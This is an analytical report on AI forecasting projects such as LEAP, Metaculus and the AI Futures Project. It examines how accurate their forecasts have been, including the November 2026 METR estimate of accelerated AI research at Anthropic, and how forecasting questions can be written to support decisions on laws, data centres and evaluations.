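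The lag in months could nevertheless become shorter. If testers notice a crossing only once models are one doubling past the threshold, the lag is seven months in the slower case and four in the faster one. The shorter lag would help little if a safeguard takes a fixed time to prepare, because models would already be at twice the threshold in both cases and would improve more quickly from there in the faster one.

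### When will METR's new suite saturate?

Suppose METR has to decide in January 2027 whether to start on a successor to its November suite or wait until July. The successor would take 12 months to build. METR could ask:

*Will METR's task suite of November 2026 stop separating leading AI models by (a) 30 June 2027, (b) 31 December 2027 and (c) 30 June 2028?*

The following rules would settle the answer:

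- **Suite.** The suite consists of the tasks behind METR's update of 20 November 2026. METR may repair or remove tasks and add up to 10% new ones. A larger addition counts as a successor.
- **Leading model.** A model counts if it is among the three highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index on the day METR publishes its result.
- **Stop separating.** This happens when METR has published, for two leading models, 95% intervals for the 50% task time horizon in which the upper end is more than six times the lower end. A statement by METR that the suite can no longer give a reliable upper limit for leading models also counts.
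- **Timing.** The date of the second such interval, or of the statement, decides. Results from before 1 January 2027 don't count.
- **Missing results.** If METR publishes no result for a leading model in the six months before one of the dates, three reviewers named before the question opens decide that part by majority. They use METR's unpublished results or, if there are none, other testers' results on tasks of similar length.
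- **Early retirement.** If METR stops using the suite before it has stopped separating models, the parts still open are annulled.

The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the old suite would both have met the six-fold test.

A saturated suite remains a problem until its successor is ready, so an early start can help even if saturation comes first. Starting in January instead of July would save six months without a working suite if saturation came by the end of 2027, and about three months on average if it came in the first half of 2028. If forecasters gave 60% for (b) and 85% for (c), the expected saving would be

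$$0.60 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 3 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

METR could weigh this against having six months' less knowledge of what models can do when it designs the tasks. If (a) is also high, METR will need another way to assess models during 2027, no matter when it starts on the successor.

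## What do current forecasting projects ask, and who uses the answers?

Forecasting projects mostly ask how capable AI will be and how it will affect the economy and society, usually by the end of a chosen year. They rarely ask about interventions. A regularly updated forecast, mainly from one small team, covers the decision windows for laws and training decisions, but none covers the window for new data centre sites. There is little public evidence that forecasts have changed decisions, partly because, forecasters say, their best examples are confidential.

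### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run its LEAP survey roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Each survey, or *wave*, has five or six questions. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every wave, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three.

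People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Of the experts who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed.

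For a quantity such as AI's share of electricity use, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The scoring rule rewards honest answers. If someone's 25th percentile is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

$$0.25\,(y-q) \text{ if } y \ge q, \qquad 0.75\,(q-y) \text{ if } y < q$$

The penalty for guessing too high is therefore three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount, and a forecaster does best by naming a value the outcome has a three-in-four chance of exceeding. These three percentiles don't show how probability is spread within the lowest and highest quarters, so they wouldn't reveal a 10% chance of a danger arriving very soon.

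The institute settles questions with published data where it can. Otherwise it plans to ask the panel on the target date for its best estimate. One early question instead asked panelists to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, which led to a dispute over what the answers meant.

Most waves of the monthly surveys ask new questions, so forecasts aren't updated every month. The first repeated question came after nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Knowing how much opinions move in nine months would help anyone deciding whether to wait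 for a better forecast, but this scale is too abstract for a decision about a law or a data centre.

### The other projects

| Project | Typical question | How far ahead | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | How large will an effect of AI be in a given year? | Months to decades | Monthly, mostly with new questions |
| AI Impacts survey | When will AI be able to do a task? | Years to decades | 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
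| Metaculus | Will a particular event happen? | Weeks to decades | Whenever a forecaster changes an answer |
| Prediction markets | Will a particular event happen? | Mostly weeks or months | With every trade |
| AI Futures Project | When will AI automate AI research? | Months to decades | About quarterly |
| Epoch AI | How fast are computing power and capabilities growing? | Mostly the present, with some projections | Frequently |

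The AI Impacts survey reaches the most researchers, 2,778 in its 2023 round, but it is the least suitable for timing a decision. Those researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, so an official who still relies on the 2023 forecasts may be using badly outdated ones.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has more than 24,000 questions, and AI is only one of its many subjects. In mid-2026, its front page included questions about the Pope's travel plans and SpaceX's share price. Its collection on AI and jobs, which includes *Laborers and Movers*, forecasts employment in 2027, 2030 and 2035, using round years much as LEAP does.

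Prediction markets update fastest but are poor at long horizons. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe happens within four years, the true chance is 5%, and the price is 8 cents. A trader who spots the mistake can bet against the catastrophe for 92 cents and expect 95 cents back after four years, a return of less than 1% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, the trader would earn more from a savings account, so the price stays wrong.

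The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, covers fewer subjects, but its questions are closer to what planners need. It forecasts when AI will automate coding and AI research, and it made an extra revision in November 2026. Epoch AI mostly publishes measurements and trends, so planners usually have to turn them into probabilities themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has several AI models estimate each week the chances of catastrophes, including how those chances would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on traditional questions. How well they do on conditional forecasts is still an open question.

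An agency with an unusual question may therefore no longer have to wait for a forecasting project to ask it, but it still has to know what to ask. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the main test of AI forecasters doesn't cover deciding what to ask. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point seems right.

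### What LEAP's questions cover

The count below uses the full question list for LEAP's first three waves and the institute's highlight reports for Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10. It covers 39 questions, leaving out two open-ended ones and one about classrooms that panelists misunderstood. A question with several target dates counts once in each row that matches one of them. The dates come from the question texts and published results. Questions about the year an event will happen have their own row. One question, about open and closed models, has no date in the summary list and appears only in the count of subjects.

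| Time from survey to target date | Waves 1 to 3 | Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 months | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 to 3 years | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 to 6 years | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| More than 10 years | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Asks for the year of an event | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Almost half the questions have target dates four to six years ahead, and almost half have target dates more than ten years ahead. No fixed date is between 14 and 24 months ahead, a range that covers most of the decision window for a California statute. This is mainly because the questions use round years. When panelists answered questions about 2027 in the summer of 2025, the end of 2027 was more than two years away. By December 2026, it is a suitable distance away for a state law, but the answers are more than a year old unless the panel has updated them.

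Of the questions, 12 are about AI adoption and the economy, 12 about society, health and harm, 11 about AI capabilities and 3 about inputs such as electricity. Only one is directly about government action. Recent waves have also had longer horizons. Wave 10, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered life expectancy in 2100.

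The count covers only a sample of the questions, since the highlight reports don't include all of them. It also leaves out Waves 5 to 7, one of which dealt with security and geopolitics and may well have included questions about government action.

### How the forecasts fit the five interventions

The windows below are counted from the date of the decision and use the lead times and review intervals from the earlier examples.

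| Intervention | Window (months) | Closest source | Regularly updated forecast in the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or federal law | 12 to 36 | AI Futures Project | Yes for the date of automated AI research, no for whether the law's definitions will last |
| New data centre site | 64 to 76 | LEAP on electricity and capacity | No |
| Export control | 12 to 24, or about 48 for China's own chips | Epoch AI's chip estimates | Partly, but without probabilities for China's share |
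| Training or release | 0 to 6 | AI Futures Project | Yes for general progress, no for a particular unreleased model |
| Evaluation suite | 12 to 18 | METR's task time horizon | Partly, by extending the trend |

For a data centre site chosen in December 2026, the window starts in April 2032. LEAP's capacity forecasts stop in 2030, and its next electricity forecast is for 2040.

An official's choice of forecasting project can matter more than any update to a project's forecasts. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the expert gives a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. To count as AGI, a system must outperform most professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project expects the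 automation of AI research much sooner.

Someone who treats AGI as the danger and uses LEAP's dates would see hardly any chance of it arriving 24 to 36 months from now, and could wait a year before starting work on a federal law. Someone worried about automated AI research in 2027 might also see little chance of it arriving in that window, because they expect it sooner, probably before the law could take effect. Both could decide against starting the law now, for opposite reasons. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve and partly about which event to plan for.

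LEAP is more useful for harm that builds up over time. In Wave 9, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $50 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid. A federal law started now might take effect in 2029. At a constant growth rate between 2028 and 2031, losses that year would be about $38 billion with slow progress or $56 billion with rapid progress. A legislator could estimate how much of that loss the law would prevent and compare that amount with the law's cost.

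A forecast with the right horizon can still be wrong. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most of the recent forecasts predicted slower AI progress than occurred.

### Forecasts of government action

The government question in Wave 9 was when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Panelists who expected an early restriction mentioned the EU's powers under the AI Act from August 2026. Others thought companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily, or that governments would regulate the use of AI rather than its release.

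The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because both models were already out, although Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier. A company planning a launch would want to know about restrictions both before and after release, because losing its foreign customers after three days could be almost as costly as never getting them.

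The main problem for a legislator is that a high probability of government action could mean either that dangerous models are coming or that governments have become more willing to act. A legislator deciding whether to create a power to block releases needs to know what would happen without it. Forecasts of government action are more useful to people who have to react to a decision than to those making it. For example, California would benefit from knowing whether Congress is likely to override its laws, and a cloud company would benefit from knowing whether it will soon need an export licence.

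The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* include a question about whether the United States will introduce or expand export controls on AI chips or cloud access, which would help such a company. The site shows a running consensus, so users can see how the forecast changes. Other projects have asked about governments only once. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts whether the government would lead a future project to build advanced AI (*The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*). Brandt and Segal report what foreign policy experts expect for 2035 (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*). Those forecasts may help with long-term strategy, but they look too far ahead to help time a law or an export control.

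### Do forecasts reach policy strategy?

Leicht argued in *Powerless Predictions* (2025) that many people forecast AI progress and many advocate AI policies, but hardly anyone works out what the forecasts mean for political strategy. This matters because advocates of AI policies succeed mainly in *policy windows*, the short periods when politicians are willing to act, such as after a first case of major misuse. The timing of these windows depends on politics, unlike that of decision windows, which depends on when the danger arrives. Policy windows can close before an organisation has drafted a proposal, so Leicht thinks organisations have to predict them and prepare in advance.

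Leicht's evidence is a list of failures by AI safety advocates in 2023 and 2024. They didn't allow for compute thresholds becoming less precise, which he says contributed to the veto of SB 1047. They also didn't foresee the political polarisation that led to the repeal of Biden's executive order. These examples show that the campaigns went badly, but not that better use of forecasts would have saved them. Leicht picked the examples afterwards, and several of the failures were about politics, which LEAP asks very little about.

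The cases described earlier further support his argument about preparation. America's remote-access rule and the EU's nudification ban came quickly because officials already had a draft rule or an amendment under way. But preparation isn't always enough. Congress was already discussing AI bills before the Hugging Face break-in and still hasn't passed a law in response.

Forecasters could help by predicting the events that open policy windows. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If it happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly

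$$0.62 \times 0.25 \approx 16\%$$

for such an event by 2031. The chance of a policy window is probably higher, because smaller scandals can open one too.

Leicht advises each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. An organisation that expects job losses to become the first big political issue about AI, for instance, would ally itself with unions and prepare policies for displaced workers. If it were wrong, it could become nearly obsolete, but Leicht accepts this because other organisations would have made different bets. The strategy makes sense for a large and varied group of organisations, but less so if they all read the same forecasts and depend on the same funders, because they might then all bet on the same future.

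### The dispute over funding

In 2026, people in the effective altruism movement argued over whether forecasting is overrated and should lose funding. Critics wanted proof that forecasts had improved decisions. One suggested that the Forecasting Research Institute should estimate how much money a changed decision was worth and how much its forecast had raised the chance of that change. The same critic warned that people who work in forecasting have a reason to overrate it.

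The institute's chief executive replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies, senior American national security officials and research at government agencies. Most of the details are confidential, though the institute has shared them with its funders. The public evidence includes citations, for example in the *International AI Safety Report*.

The best public example of a forecast informing a decision concerns AI benchmarks. In an earlier tournament, forecasters predicted that most existing benchmarks would saturate within a few years. According to the institute, this helped persuade the funder Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones, and the funder's public announcement cites the tournament. The forecast came before the decision and addressed something the decision depended on. But Coefficient Giving might have done the same without it, since many researchers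 could see that benchmarks were saturating.

The other examples are weaker. A citation shows that someone found a forecast worth mentioning, and a meeting with officials shows that they were interested, but neither shows that the forecast changed anyone's decision. The confidential cases may be better, but outsiders can't tell. Critics have shown that public proof is lacking, but we would expect that whether the confidential work was valuable or useless.

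Neither side has enough evidence to justify ending the funding or continuing it without conditions. One reasonable condition would be that clients write down what they intend to do before they see a forecast. The institute could later publish how often clients changed their minds, without naming them. This would show whether the forecasts had made any difference, though not whether the new decisions were better. The institute could also use these records to learn which kinds of question are worth asking again, which would be useful because its chief executive admits that fitting forecasts to decision makers' needs is still a big challenge.

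## How accurate are AI forecasts at these horizons?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. Abilities that forecasters expected within 6 to 24 months often arrived 7 to 12 months early, and some they expected later arrived years early. Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. In August 2026, some of the best-informed forecasters also badly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research, which is a different kind of error and the one that matters most in December 2026.

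### Errors in months

Measuring a forecast's error in months, rather than percentage points, lets people compare it with a lead time. In August 2025, Todd joined the LEAP panel and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, so the forecast was at least 12 months too slow.

The table converts other forecasts in the same way. "Early" means that the event came before the forecast date.

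| Forecast | Looked ahead | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most LEAP panelists: AI assists 4% of work tasks by end of 2025 | About 4 months | 5.7% | Early, months unknown |
| LEAP medians: 80% task time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 8 months | 3.1 hours, published in May | About 7 to 8 months early |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by end of 2026 | About 16 months | 53% by end of 2025 | At least 12 months early |
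| *AI 2027*: measurable predictions up to August 2026 | 16 months | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace | 2 to 5 months late |
| Todd: 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | About 5 years | 94% by September 2026 | More than 3 years early |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem by about 2054 | About 30 years | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 | About 28 years early |

Todd writes that most forecasters expected a three-hour horizon and that AI reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That result exceeded only the public's median. At a four-month doubling time, AI would have passed the other two medians within a month.

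The panelists started from a horizon of 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year would require the horizon to double about every seven months, as in METR's older trend. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6. When the survey ran, from 20 April to 11 May, an existing model had nearly reached the level the panelists were predicting for December.

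Revenue forecasts missed by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were earning $100 billion by July, at least five months early. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the *AI 2027* forecast was only about three months behind. Todd's forecast of $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, because revenue would have to more than double in five months.

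Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. The early rise in benchmark scores is therefore not enough reason for a legislator to expect mass unemployment early too. Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

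Leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction. Todd found that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. He calls them only a little too optimistic. That is fair for planning a law, but a six-month training delay can be pointless if the event it was timed for comes a year late. Their boldest prediction, Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027, is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance.

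The largest error comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

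### An older surprise

In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. They predicted that the best score on MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, would be 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. The best model reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years early. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, but overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model.

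Lifland, who had taken part, wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on the first two benchmarks. He moved his median date for artificial general intelligence from 2060 to 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

In a second round, scored in 2023, Steinhardt judged that his forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's had been well calibrated. Shifting those forecasts several years earlier to correct for the first round's errors would have made them worse.

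### Why the record looks so one-sided

Some of the imbalance comes from when people score the forecasts. An event forecast for 2030 can happen early, but nobody can show that it is late until 2030 has passed. A review written in October 2026 was therefore bound to find mostly early arrivals among the long-range forecasts.

Forecasts whose dates have passed give a fairer test, and they have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which put it roughly three months behind by the end of 2025. They later raised the figure to 75%. *AI 2027* described an unusually fast future, and its authors' median dates were later, so the result doesn't mean that they expected too much. But it does show that AI forecasts don't always underestimate the pace of progress.

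The developments that arrived earlier than forecast also share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when it was closer to one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts have been more accurate since. Ten forecasts that all assume the slower trend will all be wrong if it doesn't hold, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

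### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it.

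METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A simple calculation turns this into the speed-up due to AI alone:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

Lifland and colleagues arrived at the same figure. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

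A speed-up of 1.7 may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress takes far more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Better software and more training compute both contribute to progress. If software normally contributes a share $\sigma$ and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve faster by a factor of

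$$s = 1 + \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

for total progress to double. This gives 3 if software contributes half and 2.5 if it contributes two thirds. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up labour by a factor $u$ speeds up software progress by only $\sqrt{u}$, so $u$ has to be about 6 to 9.

Cotra allows for more uncertainty and gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. It is encouraging that these figures are close, but the calculation uses a very simple model, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

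### What the August forecast missed

METR's report overturned the forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In that update, published on 16 August, the forecasters barely changed their dates and said they felt somewhat more confident. Their preferred method started from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It placed full automation of coding at an uplift of about 20.

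Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April had given an uplift of 4, and correcting the surveys for an unusually strong model gave a doubling time of three and a half months. Those figures would have put full automation in about January 2027, 16 months sooner.

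Kokotajlo had sensible reasons for the slower figures. An experiment by METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, employees probably exaggerate, and two colleagues he respected thought uplift was growing more slowly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also shows that his extra confidence came from getting nearly the same date with three methods, based on uplift, revenue and METR's task time horizon. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

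Outsiders also lacked information. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold. If so, the public found out 16 weeks later.

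Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. He found METR's estimate unsurprising and thinks people who changed their minds because of it should have done so months earlier.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much to change their minds. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate is probably the best available, because METR saw far more than anyone else outside the company. But if the true speed-up is near the low end of METR's range, the August model was much less wrong than it looks.

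### Later, then earlier

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have published their predictions for years, so readers can see how far an expert's forecast can move. The table gives their median years for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
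| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their median forecasts back by about two and a half years and three and a half years, respectively, because they had corrected their model and progress had been slightly slower than they expected.

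In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They now believed that METR's task time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the original timelines, moved its date for a similar milestone only from 2032 to 2031 in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

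METR's report caused the next jump. All the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

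Checking the date with several methods gives results that span about 16 months. The main model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gives late 2027, and extending staff members' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on data from one company.

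### Erdil's dissent

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when computing power and real-world data are roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback will probably produce years of progress within months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support that prediction, and gives such a speedup a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

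METR's report suggests that AI is speeding up research now, but it doesn't settle Erdil's doubt about how long the speedup can sustain itself before computing power or data runs short. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are closer than their medians suggest. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If Erdil's 20% is spread evenly over the 25 months from December 2026, about 5% falls in the first six months and 10% in months 12 to 24. At a cost-loss ratio of 10%, the 5% is too low to justify a laboratory delay whose only purpose is to prepare for this event, while the 10% makes a California statute a close call.

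Other forecasts fall between them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns equally against plans that need more time than a 2027 arrival would allow and plans that fail if the critical events come later.

### What the errors mean for each lead time

Training and release decisions depend on the next few months, so the accuracy of long-range forecasts matters little for them. The serious mistake in 2026 was about the present, and embedded evaluators could help governments avoid another such mistake.

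A forecast error of 7 to 12 months is about as long as it takes to build a new evaluation suite, so a team that relies on a typical 2025 forecast could finish its suite just as models saturate it.

The decision window for a law is usually 12 months wide, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts moved by one and a half to three and a half years within months. If Ord is right that such forecasts won't settle before the danger arrives, a legislature would do better to assume a wide range of dates from the start, so that some probability falls within the window for almost any median.

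Decisions about data centre sites and China's own chip production need forecasts four to six years ahead, but very few forecasts at that range have been scored. The capability forecasts that can already be scored are the ones that came true early. Decisions with such long lead times need reasons that hold over a wide range of dates.

### How much to correct

Suppose an official decides that the forecasters in the earlier invented example are a year too slow. In their original forecast, the chance of the danger arriving was 15% in the law's window and 15% in the window for a laboratory delay. Moving every date 12 months earlier puts 35% of the probability in the past, where the danger evidently didn't arrive, so the official has to divide the rest among the remaining 65%. The law's window now holds

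$$\frac{82 - 75}{65} \approx 11\%$$

and the window for the delay holds about 19%. Both measures still pass at a cost-loss ratio of 10%, but the correction, like the revised forecast in that example, strengthens the case for the quick one and weakens the case for the slow one.

The correction is reasonable for a 2025 forecast of benchmark scores, particularly if the forecast assumed the older trend. LEAP's median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. If Todd's forecast of 6 hours for the end of 2026 is right and the four-month doubling time continues, models will reach the eight-hour mark around February 2027.

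Moving a forecast earlier isn't reasonable if it already accounts for the surprise. Moving the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher a year earlier would put it in 2026, which has less than a month left. The record also doesn't justify moving forecasts of unemployment or economic growth, which have been about right so far. If it is unclear whether a forecaster has already adjusted, an official can average the corrected and uncorrected probabilities. In the example, this gives 13% for the law and 17% for the delay.

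## How should forecasting questions be written so that a decision can rest on them?

A forecasting question helps with a decision if different answers would lead to different choices and the forecast shows what the choice itself would change. A question with clear resolution criteria can be settled without dispute and still mislead the decision maker if it measures a correlation instead of a causal effect, an opinion instead of an event, or the result of a test that has little to do with the danger.

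### Correlation taken for cause

Someone deciding whether to support a law wants to know what it would do. They can ask for two *conditional forecasts*, the probability of a disaster if the law passes and the probability if it doesn't. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for such a pair. The law was a pause on training frontier models, passed before the end of 2026, and the disaster was an event caused mainly by AI with more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave a 62% chance of a disaster if the pause passed and 8% if it didn't.

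The model's explanation attributes the higher risk of disaster to the events that would lead to a pause, not to the pause itself. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that a Congress and president so opposed to the idea would agree to it only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. The forecast may have been sound, but a policymaker could easily conclude from it that a pause makes a disaster almost eight times as likely. A policymaker needs a *causal forecast*, which compares what would happen with and without the pause if everything before the decision were the same.

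The following invented numbers roughly reproduce the model's forecasts:

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of a pause | Disaster with a pause | Disaster without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 5% | 28% | 66% | 80% |
| No shock | 95% | 0.1% | 4% | 5% |

The pause makes a disaster less likely in both situations. But about 94% of pauses follow a shock, so the conditional forecast is

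$$0.94 \times 66\% + 0.06 \times 4\% \approx 62\%$$

The causal forecast uses the chance of each situation before anyone decides:

$$0.05 \times 66\% + 0.95 \times 4\% \approx 7.1\%$$

The same calculation without a pause gives 8.8%. The pause therefore lowers the risk by about a fifth, even though the conditional forecasts make it look very dangerous.

Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see causal forecasts roughly as combinations of conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast, but an AI system could handle them. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The main weakness is that the list of factors may leave out the one that matters, in which case the result will be as misleading as before but look more rigorous.

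A question can also be worded to count only disasters that begin after the law takes effect, which would exclude the shock itself. Or it could compare a bill that passes by two votes with one that fails by two, since the events leading up to each vote would probably be similar.

### Which decisions allow a causal forecast?

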